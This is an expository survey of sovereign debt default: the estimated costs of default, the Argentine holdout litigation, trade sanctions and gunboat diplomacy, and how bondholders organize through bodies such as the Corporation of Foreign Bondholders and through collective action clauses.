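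Output can grow after a default and still be lower than it would have been without one. Measuring the difference by comparing defaulters with all other countries would be misleading, because most of the others weren't in trouble. In *Sovereigns Going Bust* (2019), Dmitry Kuvshinov and Kaspar Zimmermann estimated how likely each country was to default in each year, given the state of its economy. They then gave more weight to countries that had looked likely to default but hadn't, and to countries that had defaulted when it looked unlikely. After this reweighting, defaulters and non-defaulters had about the same estimated risk of default beforehand.

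By their estimate, a default lowered output by 2.7% at first and by 3.7% after five years, when the loss was greatest. Output recovered later. The loss was much larger when a banking crisis came at the same time.

Juan Farah-Yacoub, Clemens Graf von Luckner and colleagues reported a far greater loss in *The Social Costs of Sovereign Default* (2022). They compared each defaulter with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of countries that didn't default, chosen to resemble the defaulter in the years before it defaulted. Defaulters' output per person was 8.5% below that of their controls within three years and nearly 20% below after a decade. They also found more poverty, more infant deaths and shorter lives in the defaulting countries.

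Both methods compare defaulters with countries that looked similar beforehand, and both fail if the defaulters also differed in ways the researchers couldn't observe. A government that has lost control of its budget, or is about to lose a war, may default and also let its hospitals run down. Researchers could then wrongly attribute the hospitals' decline to the default. The estimated losses after a decade are the least certain, because more can happen to a country in ten years than in one.

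The smaller estimates leave much of the puzzle of high debts unexplained. If losses last five years and are discounted at 10%, as in the earlier example, a yearly loss of 3% of GDP has a present value of about 11% of one year's GDP. A government that expects a 40% haircut would then gain from defaulting once its debt passed about 28% of GDP. The textbook model described earlier assumes that output falls by 7% during exclusion, roughly twice what Kuvshinov and Zimmermann measured.

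### What court rulings did to Argentine shares

The ideal way to measure the costs of default would be to make it more likely in some countries, at random, and watch what happened. In *The Costs of Sovereign Default* (2017), Benjamin Hébert and Jesse Schreger used a lawsuit against Argentina that came close to such an experiment.

Most holders of the bonds on which Argentina had defaulted in 2001 later exchanged them for new ones worth much less. A few refused and sued in New York for full payment. The court barred Argentina from paying the holders of the new bonds unless it also paid those who had refused, and the government had vowed not to pay them. Each ruling for the creditors therefore made a new default more likely, while each ruling or delay in Argentina's favour made it less likely. Because the judges were interpreting a contract, their decisions gave little new information about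 Argentina's economy.

Hébert and Schreger inferred the probability of default from the price of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. They then looked at the shares of Argentine companies that traded in New York. On an ordinary day, bad news about the economy might push share prices down and default risk up together, so a simple comparison of the two would mislead. On days with rulings, default risk had an additional reason to move. Their main method uses only the additional movement:

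$$\text{effect} = \frac{C_{\text{ruling}} - C_{\text{other}}}{V_{\text{ruling}} - V_{\text{other}}}$$

Here $V$ is the variance of changes in default probability, which measures how much that probability moves, and $C$ is the covariance of those changes with share returns, which measures how far the two move together. Suppose $V$ is 4 on other days and 20 on ruling days, and $C$ is -1 on other days and -10.6 on ruling days. The effect is $-9.6/16 = -0.6$, so an extra percentage point of default probability lowers share prices by 0.6%. The subtraction removes the effect of ordinary news if such news matters about as much on ruling days as on other days.

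Hébert and Schreger found that a rise of 10 percentage points in the probability of default lowered the value of Argentine shares by about 6% and weakened one measure of the exchange rate by about 1%.

This is the best evidence that default itself does harm, since a recession in Argentina can't explain a New York judge's rulings. It also supports Levy Yeyati and Panizza's suggestion that the harm begins when people come to expect a default. But share prices reflect the expected profits of listed companies, which can fall much further than national output. The study also concerns an unusual default, in which a court blocked a government from paying creditors it was willing to pay. Investors may have feared how the government would next treat companies and change currency controls as much as they feared the missed payment.

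### Four theories compared

Most studies test one reason for repayment at a time. Eberhardt tested four together in one statistical model: reputation, punishment by creditors, domestic politics, and spillovers from other countries. His main results cover 141 defaults in 102 developing and emerging economies between 1970 and 2015. The model estimates the chance that a country will begin a default in a given year, based on conditions over the previous three years.

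None of the four can be observed directly, so he used substitutes. For reputation, he used the share of years since 1950 that a country had spent in default and the time since its last default. For punishment, he used the cost of trading with the country, on the theory that a country with high trade costs has more to fear from reprisals. For politics, his measures included how democratic a government was and how long its regime had lasted. For spillovers, he used either the number of defaults elsewhere or economic conditions in other countries, such as inflation and foreign reserves.

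Eberhardt's full model assigned a higher risk to a year in which a default began than to a year without one 83% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The figure dropped to 79% without the reputation measures and to 78% without the spillover measures. It barely changed when he removed the measures of punishment or politics. Eberhardt concluded that reputation and spillovers matter most. A country's foreign reserves also gave it considerable protection, and the evidence for punishment was not statistically significant.

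Countries that had spent more of their past in default were less likely to default again, which Eberhardt takes as a sign that a bad record disciplines a government. But his method mostly compares each country with itself at other times, and that could produce the same pattern without any discipline. For example, a country whose only default lasted from 1983 to 1990 had a clean record beforehand, but by 1991 it had spent about a fifth of the years since 1950 in default. Because it didn't default again, its bad record would seem to have made default less likely, even if the record had no effect.

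His definition of default is also broad. Of the 174 events in his full sample, 113 were exceptionally large IMF loans without a default as the rating agency Standard & Poor's defines it. A government may take such a loan to keep paying its bondholders, as Thailand did in 1997. The study is therefore better at predicting when governments get into financial trouble than at explaining why they choose to pay.

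The finding on spillovers is easier to believe, because defaults cluster. Eberhardt cites research by Graciela Kaminsky and Pablo Vega-García, who classed almost two-thirds of Latin America's debt crises in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries as part of systemic crises. A crisis in London could cut off credit to a whole continent. Governments may also choose to default when others do, hoping for better terms from lenders dealing with several debtors at once. Eberhardt couldn't separate this choice from bad luck. He also found no effect of punishment, but this is weak evidence that there is none, since trade costs are a rough measure of what a government fears from its creditors.

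### What happens to the people in charge

The politicians who decide to default seem to suffer more reliably than their economies do. Borensztein and Panizza studied 19 defaults between 1980 and 2003 for which they had election results from before and after. According to Eberhardt's summary of their figures, the ruling coalition lost votes in all but one case, and the median loss was 52% of its earlier vote share. A loss of that size would take a coalition from 40% of the vote to about 19%. Finance ministers also lost their jobs more often than in normal times.

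Voters might have thrown out many of these governments for the recession alone, so default may not account for the whole loss. The prospect of losing office also doesn't always favour creditors. A minister who expects to be dismissed on the day of a default has reason to put it off for another six months, by running down reserves or borrowing at very high interest rates, even if an earlier settlement would have cost the country less. This can explain why governments hold out for so long, and why output has often fallen a long way by the time they default.

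### The latest count

The Bank of Canada and the Bank of England maintain a database of government debt in default. The 2025 edition (Bank of Canada, 2025) lists 86 sovereigns in default in 2024, down from 92 the year before. They had $425 billion of debt in default, or 0.4% of the world's public debt, and none of them was an advanced economy.

The number is so high because the definition counts any interruption of scheduled payments and any attempt to renegotiate a debt, including debts to other governments, development banks and suppliers. Official lenders held $177 billion of the total and private lenders abroad held $243 billion. Only 11 sovereigns were still in default on foreign-currency bonds after five others, including Ghana and El Salvador, restructured theirs.

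Thirteen of the 86 sovereigns owed 90% of the money, and Venezuela, Russia, Iraq and Lebanon alone owed 55%. Venezuela was in default on 53 billion dollars of foreign-currency bonds, Russia on 49 billion and Lebanon on 43 billion. Russia's default has little to do with the theories of repayment, because Russia had the money but Western sanctions blocked the usual ways of paying.

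## Trade sanctions, lawsuits and military force

If a government can default and then save abroad, its lenders need some way to hurt it directly. Over the past two centuries, lenders have tried to disrupt the trade of defaulting governments, sued them, and asked their own governments to send warships.

### Bargaining over a country's trade

Bulow and Rogoff thought that a country that defaults is most vulnerable through its trade. A government that repudiates its debts has to send its exports by roundabout routes so that creditors can't seize them. It also loses trade credit, the short-term bank lending that lets importers and exporters who barely know each other do business. In their 1989 bargaining model, a country makes payments so that its lenders will leave its trade alone.

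Suppose a country exports goods worth 20 billion dollars a year, and trading while in default would cost it 10% of that, or 2 billion. The lenders would recover less than 2 billion, because part of the loss goes on lawyers and longer shipping routes. Both sides are therefore better off if the country pays the lenders something and they let it trade freely. They bargain over the amount, and the country can reopen the negotiation at any time.

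In the model, the two sides take turns making offers, and delay costs both of them. Goods lose value in storage at a rate $\gamma$, the government discounts the future at a rate $\delta$, and the lenders could be earning interest $r$ elsewhere. If offers follow one another quickly, the lenders end up with a share $q$ of export revenue:

$$q = \min\left(\beta,\ 1-\frac{1}{P},\ h\right), \qquad h = \frac{\gamma+\delta}{(\gamma+\delta)+(\gamma+r)}$$

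Here $P$ is the price of the exports abroad relative to their value at home, and $\beta$ is the share of revenue that the country would lose by trading in default. The lenders can't get more than $\beta$, because the country would otherwise ship its goods without a deal. They also can't get more than $1-1/P$, the country's whole gain from trade, because it would otherwise consume the goods itself. The share $h$ is what they would get if the country had neither alternative, and it depends on which side is more impatient.

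Suppose the goods lose 10% of their value a year in storage, the government discounts the future at 15% a year, lenders can earn 5% elsewhere, and the exports are worth 25% more abroad than at home. Then $h$ is 62.5%, the gain from trade is 20%, and the cost of defiance is 10%. The country pays the smallest of these, which is 10% of its 20 billion in export revenue, or 2 billion a year. At 5% interest, lenders will lend it up to 40 billion. If exports are a fifth of GDP, the country can borrow 40% of GDP under a threat to only a tenth of its trade.

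A bigger threat helps the lenders only up to a point. If they could destroy half the country's export revenue, they would still collect only 20% of it, because the country would rather keep its goods at home than pay more. If trade were so valuable that the country had to bargain, a rise in world interest rates from 5% to 10% would cut the lenders' share from 62.5% to about 56%, because they would be more impatient to invest their money elsewhere. Bulow and Rogoff suggested that this partly explained why poor countries defaulted more when interest rates rose in the early 1980s.

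The ceiling limits what the debt is worth, whatever its face value. If the country in the example owes 60 billion on paper, it still pays 2 billion a year, and lenders who forgive 10 billion lose nothing. In July 1987, loans to several governments traded well below face value, with banks bidding 81 cents on the dollar for Colombia's debt, 55 for Brazil's and 11 for Peru's.

Creditors' governments can end up paying too. If a default would disrupt American trade with Mexico, American exporters would also lose, so Mexico and the banks that lent to it can each hold out, hoping the US government will contribute to a settlement. Bulow and Rogoff thought the banks might have counted on this when they made the loans.

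Debtor governments had few figures for what sanctions would cost. Peruvian officials estimated that trading around sanctions would cost 10% to 15% of the value of the country's trade. For Argentina, Brazil and Mexico in 1984, Bulow and Rogoff calculated that losing 3% of GDP to a disruption would cost more than paying 5% of their foreign debt every year. Politicians spoke as if they took the threat seriously. Mexico's finance minister, Jesús Silva Herzog, said his country couldn't simply refuse to pay when it imported 30% of its food.

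The model is hard to test because the lenders in it never carry out their threat. Both sides know everything relevant, so they settle at once and trade continues. Bulow and Rogoff accepted that the model therefore could not explain the long suspensions of payment that happen in practice. Cole and Kehoe thought the theory weak because they found little evidence of direct sanctions in the twentieth century, but sanctions would also be rare if the threat of them worked.

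A better test is to study borrowers whom lenders couldn't threaten, as the economist William English did in a 1996 study of American states that defaulted in the 1840s. Foreign creditors couldn't sue these states, and a foreign navy couldn't blockade Pennsylvania without fighting the whole United States. Most of the states eventually resumed payment anyway.

In one case, the loss of trade credit did lead a government to pay, though the debt was small. Weidenmier (2004), in *Gunboats, Reputation, and Sovereign Repayment*, studied the bonds that the Confederacy sold in England during the American Civil War. The Confederacy issued them largely to settle overdue bills with gun contractors who had cut off its credit, and it was still making payments in March 1865, a few weeks before its capital fell. It badly needed guns for the war, so it had an unusually good reason to pay, yet the bonds covered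 less than 2% of its spending.

### Does trade fall after a default?

Andrew Rose estimated the effect of default on trade in *One Reason Countries Pay Their Debts* (2005). He used a gravity model, which predicts the trade between two countries mainly from their size and the distance between them, and checked whether trade fell below the prediction after a government renegotiated its debts through the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments. Across fifty years and more than 150 countries, trade between debtor and creditor was about 8% a year lower after a renegotiation, and the shortfall lasted around 15 years.

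If this were punishment, creditors would cut only their own trade with the debtor. Its trade with other countries should hold up, or even grow as it found new customers. José Vicente Martínez and Guido Sandleris tested this by reworking Rose's data. They found no significant further fall in the debtor's trade with creditors after allowing for a fall in its trade with everyone, according to *Supersanctions and Sovereign Debt Repayment* (Mitchener and Weidenmier, 2005).

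Their finding is evidence against the explanation that creditor governments impose tariffs and embargoes. It fits a loss of trade credit, since a large international bank finances trade with many countries and its withdrawal would hurt all of that trade. It also fits an ordinary slump, in which a poorer country with a weaker currency buys less from everyone. Robert Zymek's *Sovereign Default, International Lending, and Trade* (2012) gives some support to the credit explanation, since he found that exports fell most in industries that depend heavily on outside finance. A drop in spending at home wouldn't produce that pattern, although a domestic banking crisis might.

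A government has reason to fear losing trade, whatever the cause. But if banks withdraw trade credit because they are afraid of not being paid, the government's old lenders have less to offer in return for payment, because they have no harassment to stop. They can offer only a settlement that might reassure the other banks.

Mitchener and Weidenmier ran a similar test on the years from 1870 to 1913, using about 9,700 observations of trade between 322 pairs of countries. Default had no significant effect on trade overall, and Britain traded more with defaulters than the model predicted. Withholding trade credit should have been an easy punishment at the time, because the London bank Barings was the world's largest broker of trade credit and also invested heavily in government bonds, so it could have cut off defaulters without anyone's help. But Barings doesn't seem to have had much faith in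 this punishment, since in the 1860s it asked the British government, without success, to make Guatemala pay.

### Creditors in court

Lawsuits against defaulting governments used to be rare. *Sovereign Defaults in Court* (2021), a study of American and British court cases by Julian Schumacher, Christoph Trebesch and Henrik Enderlein, found that creditors sued in fewer than one in ten debt crises in the 1980s, but in about half of recent ones.

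Creditors still seize little, although they have had more success when a state owns a company abroad, as Venezuela does with the American refiner Citgo through its state oil company. Lawsuits can also make it harder for a government to borrow, because a creditor with an unpaid judgment may go after the proceeds if the government sells new bonds in New York. Schumacher and his co-authors found that litigation disrupted governments' access to foreign capital markets, so courts can help enforce the exclusion that lenders struggle to enforce themselves.

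Some seizures do damage out of proportion to what they recover. In October 2012 NML Capital, a fund with large claims on Argentina, persuaded a Ghanaian court to detain the *Libertad*, an Argentine naval training ship. An international tribunal ordered Ghana to release it two months later. *A rifle doesn't scare me. But we expected the Argentines to act* (2012), a post on the law blog Credit Slips, argued that military property should stay immune even if a state has signed a broad waiver of immunity. Officials negotiating a loan may agree to the waiver through inattention, but the country's leaders will feel very differently when a creditor takes a ship.

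NML did far better in New York, in the lawsuit that Hébert and Schreger used to measure the cost of default. NML, a subsidiary of the hedge fund Elliott Management, was a holdout creditor, which is one that refuses a restructuring and seeks full payment. Holders of more than 90% of the defaulted bonds accepted the exchanges of 2005 and 2010, but NML stayed out. Its lawsuit relied on a clause in its old bonds.

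The clause, known as a pari passu clause, promised that Argentina's payment obligations on the bonds would rank at least equally with its other foreign debt. Many lawyers had read it as a promise about legal rank, which matters when a court divides a bankrupt's property among creditors. No court divides up a state's property, so on that reading the clause did very little. NML argued that it also covered payment, and that Argentina couldn't keep paying the new bondholders while it paid the holdouts nothing.

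Judge Thomas Griesa, of the federal court in Manhattan, ruled in December 2011 that Argentina had broken the clause. A law that Argentina's Congress passed in 2005 had made his decision easier. It forbade the government to settle with the holdouts, which came close to ranking them below other creditors by statute.

In February 2012 Griesa ordered that whenever Argentina paid the new bondholders, it had to pay NML and its fellow plaintiffs the same proportion of what was due to them. A routine interest payment on the new bonds was 100% of what was then due on them, so if Argentina made one, it also had to pay the plaintiffs 100% of what was due on their old bonds. That came to about 1.3 billion dollars, because the whole principal and years of interest had already fallen due.

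Judge Griesa in Manhattan couldn't force Argentina to obey his order, but the order also covered the firms that handled its money. Argentina paid the holders of its new bonds through the Bank of New York Mellon, which passed the money to clearing houses and on to investors. Any of these firms that helped Argentina make a forbidden payment risked punishment for contempt of court.

An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2012 and the payment formula in 2013, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2014. Later that month Argentina sent the bank 539 million dollars for the new bondholders. Griesa barred the bank from passing it on, and at the end of July Argentina went into default with the money still in the bank's account. Argentina had another reason not to settle that year. A term in the new bonds let their holders claim any better deal that Argentina voluntarily offered the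 holdouts before the end of 2014.

Mauricio Macri became president in December 2015 and wanted to borrow abroad again. In February 2016 his government agreed to pay NML and three other large funds about 4.65 billion dollars, roughly 75% of their full claims including interest. Congress repealed the law against settling. In April Argentina sold 16.5 billion dollars of new bonds, paid the holdouts more than 9 billion, and got the injunctions lifted.

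So NML collected without finding much Argentine property to seize. Because of the injunctions, Argentina could not refuse to pay NML without also defaulting on its other bondholders, and it paid once it had a government that badly wanted to borrow on international markets again. A government willing to go without borrowing in New York could have held out longer.

The ruling is also easier to avoid now. Many governments have rewritten the clause in their new bonds to say that equal rank doesn't require equal payment. In December 2016, in a case brought by other holdouts, Griesa ruled that a state doesn't break the old clause merely by paying some creditors and not others. The earlier ruling had also depended on Argentina's other conduct, including the law of 2005.

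### Bills to limit what holdouts can collect

British politicians acted against holdouts before the Argentine ruling. In 2007 a fund called Donegal International, which had bought an old Zambian debt for about 3 million dollars, won about 15 million in the High Court in London. Under the Debt Relief (Developing Countries) Act of 2010, a creditor suing over an old debt of a country in the IMF and World Bank's relief programme for heavily indebted poor countries can recover only the amount that would remain after the programme's reduction. Parliament made the act permanent in 2011. MPs have since proposed a similar limit for countries that restructure under newer relief schemes, but ministers have preferred to change the terms of loan contracts.

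New York matters more, because its law governs about half of the bonds that developing countries sell abroad. One bill there would limit what private creditors can recover to what the US government would accept for its own loans under an international relief programme. Another would let a large majority of a country's creditors bind the rest to a restructuring. A third would revive an old defence against people who buy a debt in order to sue on it. The legislature passed none of them in its 2023, 2024 or 2025 sessions.

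Opponents say that these laws would make lenders charge more. Bulow and Rogoff's model partly supports them, since it implies that a country can borrow less if default does it less harm. But a holdout's threat doesn't benefit all lenders. Creditors have less reason to accept a haircut if they expect another creditor to be paid in full, and a restructuring that takes years costs them money as well as the country. The bills would mostly move money from creditors who refuse a deal to everyone else, and the effect on interest rates for new loans isn't obvious.

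### Warships and foreign tax collectors

Before 1914, bondholders could sometimes hope for naval help against a government that defaulted. Mitchener and Weidenmier use the term "supersanctions" for cases where foreign powers applied military pressure to a defaulting country or took control of its finances.

The Ottoman Empire lost control of some of its taxes without a war. It had stopped paying its debts in full in 1875. Under a decree of 1881, it handed the taxes on salt, tobacco and several other goods to a council of bondholders' representatives, which collected the money and paid the bondholders. In return, the creditors cut the debt by about half. The decree was formally an Ottoman law, but it was really an agreement with foreign creditors who had their governments' support.

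Egypt lost its independence after defaulting on its foreign debt in 1876. Its ruler, Ismail, had borrowed for bridges, canals and palaces until the debt quadrupled in under twenty years. British and French officials took charge of much of the budget, and in 1879 the Ottoman sultan removed Ismail at their governments' urging. Army officers then led a nationalist movement against foreign influence. After rioters killed Europeans in Alexandria in 1882, the British bombarded the city and occupied the country. Under British administration, Egypt's debt fell over about a decade from ten times its tax revenue to five times, and Egypt could again borrow abroad, at roughly half the interest rate it had paid before.

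In December 1902 Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded Venezuela and seized customs houses, after President Cipriano Castro refused to reply to foreigners' claims over unpaid bonds and property destroyed in a civil war. A German force shelled the fort at San Carlos. Castro gave way in February 1903 and agreed to arbitration. The next year a tribunal in The Hague ruled that the three blockading powers should collect before the United States and other countries that had sent no ships, which gave other creditors a reason to use force in future disputes.

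Luis María Drago, Argentina's foreign minister, protested during the blockade. He argued that a public debt could never justify a European power attacking an American state or occupying its territory, a position that became known as the Drago doctrine. He accepted that states should pay their debts, but pointed out that a lender knows it is dealing with a sovereign and can set its terms accordingly.

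President Theodore Roosevelt also wanted to keep European navies out of the Caribbean, though not for the debtors' sake. In 1904 he announced that the United States would itself intervene in countries in the region that failed to keep order or pay their debts. This policy, the Roosevelt Corollary, extended the Monroe Doctrine, which opposed European interference in the Americas. In 1905 American officials took over customs collection in the Dominican Republic, an arrangement known as a customs receivership. They set aside 55% of the revenue for creditors and gave the rest to the Dominican government.

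Mitchener and Weidenmier (2004) collected weekly bond prices for *Empire, Public Goods, and the Roosevelt Corollary* and found that the average price for countries under American influence rose by 74% in the year after Roosevelt announced the Corollary.

In 1907 a conference at The Hague adopted a convention that banned a government from using force to collect contract debts owed to its citizens by another government. The creditors' government could still use force if the debtor ignored an offer of arbitration or refused to carry out the award. The convention didn't stop the United States from taking over customs collection in Nicaragua and Haiti during the following decade.

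### Did force make governments pay?

Mitchener and Weidenmier counted 43 defaults in 25 countries between 1870 and 1913. Foreign powers used force or took control of finances after 12 of them, or 28%. After another six, private creditors acquired railways, public land or other assets. A government that defaulted therefore faced a serious risk of losing much more than its credit. Foreign financial control lasted 32 years in Egypt, 31 in the Ottoman Empire and 15 in Greece, where European powers took charge of revenues in 1898.

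Countries paid more reliably afterwards. They had spent 47% of the period in default before the intervention, and spent almost none of it in default afterwards. The spread on their bonds fell by about eight percentage points. Mitchener and Weidenmier also estimated the risk of default that lenders saw in new bonds, using the equation

$$R(1-p) - 100p = R_{UK}$$

where $p$ is the chance that investors lose everything, $R$ is the return on the new bond and $R_{UK}$ is the return on safe British bonds, both in percent. A bond issued at 8% when British bonds pay 3% implies a chance of about 4.6%. If the country can later borrow at 5%, the implied chance is about 1.9%, a fall of 59%. The average fall in their sample was 63%, though it covers only the five countries that issued bonds both before and after an intervention.

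Much of this improvement might have happened without any warships. Spreads are very high while a country is in default and fall when it settles, however the settlement comes about. Mitchener and Weidenmier cite research by Marc Flandreau and Frédéric Zumer, who found that default raised spreads by about five percentage points, but only 0.9 points of that increase remained a year after a settlement. Mitchener and Weidenmier compared the defaulters with Chile to allow for falling interest rates around the world. But Chile paid its debts throughout the period, so the comparison can't show how a defaulter's spread recovers after an ordinary settlement.

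The absence of further defaults is more impressive, since three of the six countries whose private creditors acquired assets defaulted again within a decade. Naval force or foreign control of a country's finances seems to have prevented further defaults in a way that handing over assets such as railways did not. But foreign powers usually intervened where they had strategic interests, and they may have had other reasons to keep those countries solvent. Foreign control also differs from the threat of a penalty, which may persuade a government to pay, because a government that has lost its customs houses no longer makes that decision.

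Trade also fell below the level the gravity model predicted, by about 30% in Venezuela, 20% in Greece and more than 40% in Egypt. Mitchener and Weidenmier suggest that governments without easy loans imported less, and that merchants may have turned to smuggling to avoid more efficient tax collectors.

In his 2007 book on reputation, Michael Tomz argues that creditor governments seldom used force to collect bonds, and that when they did attack a defaulter, they usually had other motives, such as harm to their citizens or rivalry with another power. Egypt fits this account fairly well. When Britain invaded in 1882, Egypt was again paying its bondholders under an 1880 settlement, and Britain also cared about the Suez Canal. Venezuela is harder to classify because the blockading powers had claims for both damaged property and unpaid bonds.

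Tomz also looked at what lenders charged. If lenders had counted on naval force to secure repayment, they should have offered better terms to weak states that a creditor's navy could easily punish. He found no sign that they offered such terms.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Mitchener and Weidenmier's best evidence shows what happened to countries after foreigners took control of their finances. Tomz asks whether the fear of foreign control made other countries pay, and whether lenders relied on that fear. Foreign control could have worked well in Egypt even if fear of it was not why Argentina or Japan paid.

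The jump in bond prices after 1904 counts against Tomz, since it suggests that investors valued an American promise to intervene. But many of the bonds were already in default, so the jump shows that investors expected to recover more on bad loans, not that they had counted on force when they made the loans. Other good news could also have affected prices over the year.

Bonds that were not in default would provide more telling evidence. If lenders relied on force, the convention of 1907 should have lowered the price of bonds from weak states with exposed ports, relative to bonds from states too strong to attack, within days of the news. Researchers could also compare countries that had injured foreigners but paid their debts with countries that had injured foreigners and defaulted. If creditor powers attacked both groups about equally often, the debts weren't the reason for the attacks.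 To measure how foreign control affected payment, researchers would need to compare defaulters under foreign control with defaulters that got similar haircuts without it.

### Debts to powers that could invade

War reparations come closer to a debt that a creditor can enforce by arms, because the creditor has usually just won a war. Simon Hinrichsen's *When Nations Can't Default* (2023) traces them from the Napoleonic Wars to Iraq. After France lost to Prussia in 1871, it owed 5 billion francs, and German troops stayed in France as security. France borrowed the money from investors and paid ahead of schedule in 1873, and the troops left. Haiti agreed to pay France 150 million francs in 1825, with French warships off its coast, and had to borrow in Paris to make even the first payment.

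Military force helps a creditor collect only if the creditor is willing to keep using it. When Germany fell behind on its reparations deliveries of coal and timber after the First World War, French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, its main industrial region, in January 1923. German workers stopped work, the currency collapsed, and France got much less than it had hoped. Germany then made reduced payments for some years, largely with borrowed American money, and stopped in the early 1930s, when its creditors did not want to send troops in again.

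After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council required it to pay a share of its oil revenue into a compensation fund. Iraq finished paying the full amount, about 52 billion dollars, in 2022. For most of that time, no army stood ready to force it to pay. Hinrichsen argues that countries sometimes repay debts they can't afford because they want to belong to international society, and after 2003 Iraq's new governments needed foreign recognition, oil buyers and relief from their other debts.

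## How bondholders organize against a defaulting state

NML could put pressure on Argentina by itself because a New York court helped it. Most bondholders own too little of a country's debt to do that, so they have to act together, usually by refusing new loans until the government offers everyone a settlement. Such cooperation is difficult because each bondholder can gain by abandoning it.

Suppose a government in default owes ten lenders 10 million dollars each. It wants to borrow again and would pay up to 65 million in total to end a lending ban. If the lenders stick together, they can get 6 million each. But the government needs only one of them to lend. It can offer that lender 9 million to settle alone and make a new loan, which costs it 51 million less than paying all ten. That lender gains 3 million, and the other nine lose their bargaining power. Each lender knows that the others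 would take such an offer, so each has reason to take it first.

Now suppose the ban holds and the government offers each of the ten lenders 6 million. If nine accept and the tenth demands his full 10 million, the total is 64 million, which the government might well pay. If two hold out, the total is 68 million and there is no deal, so every lender would like to be the only holdout.

Mark Wright argued that banks may resist the first temptation when they need one another's goodwill. Thousands of bondholders who have never met lack that reason to resist it.

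### The Corporation of Foreign Bondholders

The best-known attempt to solve these problems was the Corporation of Foreign Bondholders, which the financier Isidor Gerstenberg and other London investors founded in 1868. Because it was permanent, bondholders didn't have to organize from scratch after every default. The Corporation formed a committee for each defaulting country, negotiated for British holders, and put the terms to a meeting of bondholders. It also kept a library and published annual reports on what each government owed, so a defaulter could not easily hide its past from new investors.

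It relied on the London Stock Exchange for enforcement, because the exchange refused to list new bonds from a government in default. Flandreau (2013), in *Collective Action Clauses before they had Airplanes*, traced the refusal to 1827, when Spain was in default on two London loans and holders of those bonds heard that someone was trying to list a new Spanish security. They complained, and the exchange's committee voted 8 to 3 not to recognize trades in new securities from any defaulting government until it had made a satisfactory arrangement with its bondholders. The committee applied the rule to a Greek loan in 1832, turning it down even though Britain, France and Russia were guaranteeing it.

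Brokers could still trade an unlisted bond privately, but the exchange wouldn't enforce the trades or publish an official price. In 1862, the exchange postponed listing a new Venezuelan bond, and the bond's unofficial price fell from slightly above the issue price to 1% below it. Flandreau puts the drop at 1.5% to 2%, and thinks an outright refusal to list the bond would have lowered the price further. A government could also try to borrow in Paris or Amsterdam, although London was the largest market.

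The rule dealt with both temptations. A government couldn't get around it by paying off one lender, because the exchange wanted the agreement of bondholders in general. For the same reason, one lender couldn't keep the ban in place. Richard Thornton, a very rich investor, objected to the Venezuelan settlement of 1862, but the chairman of the bondholders' meeting reported that only a few people had voted against it. The exchange waited for Venezuela's parliament to ratify the deal and then listed the bond. Thornton kept complaining, but the exchange ignored him. He also had little hope of suing, because of sovereign immunity.

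### Did the Corporation get bondholders more money?

According to *The Corporation of Foreign Bondholders* (Mauro and Yafeh, 2003), the Corporation coordinated creditors and arranged many important restructurings, but it failed persistently in a few cases. Honduras, for example, defaulted in 1873 and didn't settle until the 1920s.

It is much harder to show that bondholders would have done worse without the Corporation of Foreign Bondholders. Defaults did get shorter, from an average of 14 years between 1821 and 1871 to 6.3 years between 1871 and 1925. But Flandreau points out that most of the defaults of the 1820s ended between 1845 and 1865, before the Corporation existed, when world trade was booming and governments had more to gain from settling.

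A comparison with New York is no more conclusive. American bondholders had no permanent council until 1933, yet foreign government bonds sold in New York in the 1920s returned 3.25% a year, against 3.11% for those sold in London, excluding loans to British colonies. Broader figures show a much larger gap, 0.71% in New York against 5.41% in London, but the New York figure includes loans to borrowers other than governments, and the London figure includes loans to the colonies, which were unlikely to default.

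The Corporation also claimed credit for work that others had begun. In 1870 the exchange refused to list new Austrian bonds after Austria forced its foreign creditors to swap tax-free bonds for taxable ones, and Gerstenberg had the news announced before the decision was official. Holders of the Austrian bonds had already protested to the exchange in August 1868, before the Corporation was operating. Between 1845 and 1868, most members of bondholder committees sat on more than one, so investors were far better organized than the Corporation suggested in its reports.

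Marc Flandreau and Juan Flores think that a few trusted underwriters, the banks that sold governments' bonds to investors, did much to make governments repay. Investors paid more for a bond sold by Rothschild or Barings because those banks had a record of choosing borrowers who paid. A default would damage that record and lose the bank future business, so it chose its clients carefully and pressed them to keep paying, without thousands of bondholders having to agree on anything. A government that lost its prestigious banker could borrow through a lesser one, but at a much higher interest rate. Flandreau and Flores also found that the prices of risky governments' bonds didn't react to the creation of the Corporation of Foreign Bondholders, which suggests that investors didn't expect it to recover much more for them.

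The evidence on the underwriters has a weakness, because a bank that picks safe borrowers will have few defaults even if it never presses anyone to repay. The banks also made mistakes. Barings almost collapsed in 1890 because of its Argentine business.

### Bank committees and majority votes

By the 1970s, banks rather than bondholders were making most of the loans to developing countries. More than 500 banks had lent to Mexico by the time it ran out of money in August 1982. A committee of about a dozen large ones, led by Citibank, negotiated for all of them. Loan contracts usually had a sharing clause, which required a bank that collected more than its share to divide the excess with the others, so a bank gained little by settling alone.

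The committee found it harder to make every bank contribute. Mexico needed new loans to keep paying interest on the old ones, so the committee asked each bank to lend an extra 7% of what it was already owed. A small bank owed 10 million dollars could refuse to lend its 700,000 and still collect interest paid with other banks' money. The head of the IMF, Jacques de Larosière, said the Fund would not lend until the banks had committed 5 billion dollars, and central banks pressed the reluctant ones to join. The committee itself could not force a bank to lend, nor could it force one to accept easier terms, since changes to payment terms generally needed every lender's consent. After Costa Rica restructured its debts in the early 1980s, one bank in a syndicate of 39 refused the deal, and an American appeals court ruled in 1985 that the old debt was still enforceable.

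From 1989 many governments swapped these loans for bonds, which investors could sell to anyone, including funds that were more willing to sue. Governments responded with collective action clauses, bond terms that let a set majority of holders bind the rest to a restructuring. These clauses were already common in bonds under English law, but they became standard under New York law only after Mexico included one in a bond in 2003. The usual threshold is 75%. In the example with ten lenders, eight could accept 6 million each and the other two would have to take the same.

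A collective action clause, which lets a large majority of bondholders bind the rest, is fairly cheap to defeat if it covers only one bond issue. If a $100 million issue trades at 30 cents on the dollar, a fund can buy just over a quarter of it for about $7.5 million and block the vote. In Greece's 2012 restructuring, holders of about €6.4 billion of bonds, mostly under foreign law, stayed out of the exchange, and Greece paid them in full. Since 2014, many new bonds have allowed a government to count votes across all its issues together, which makes a blocking stake far more expensive.

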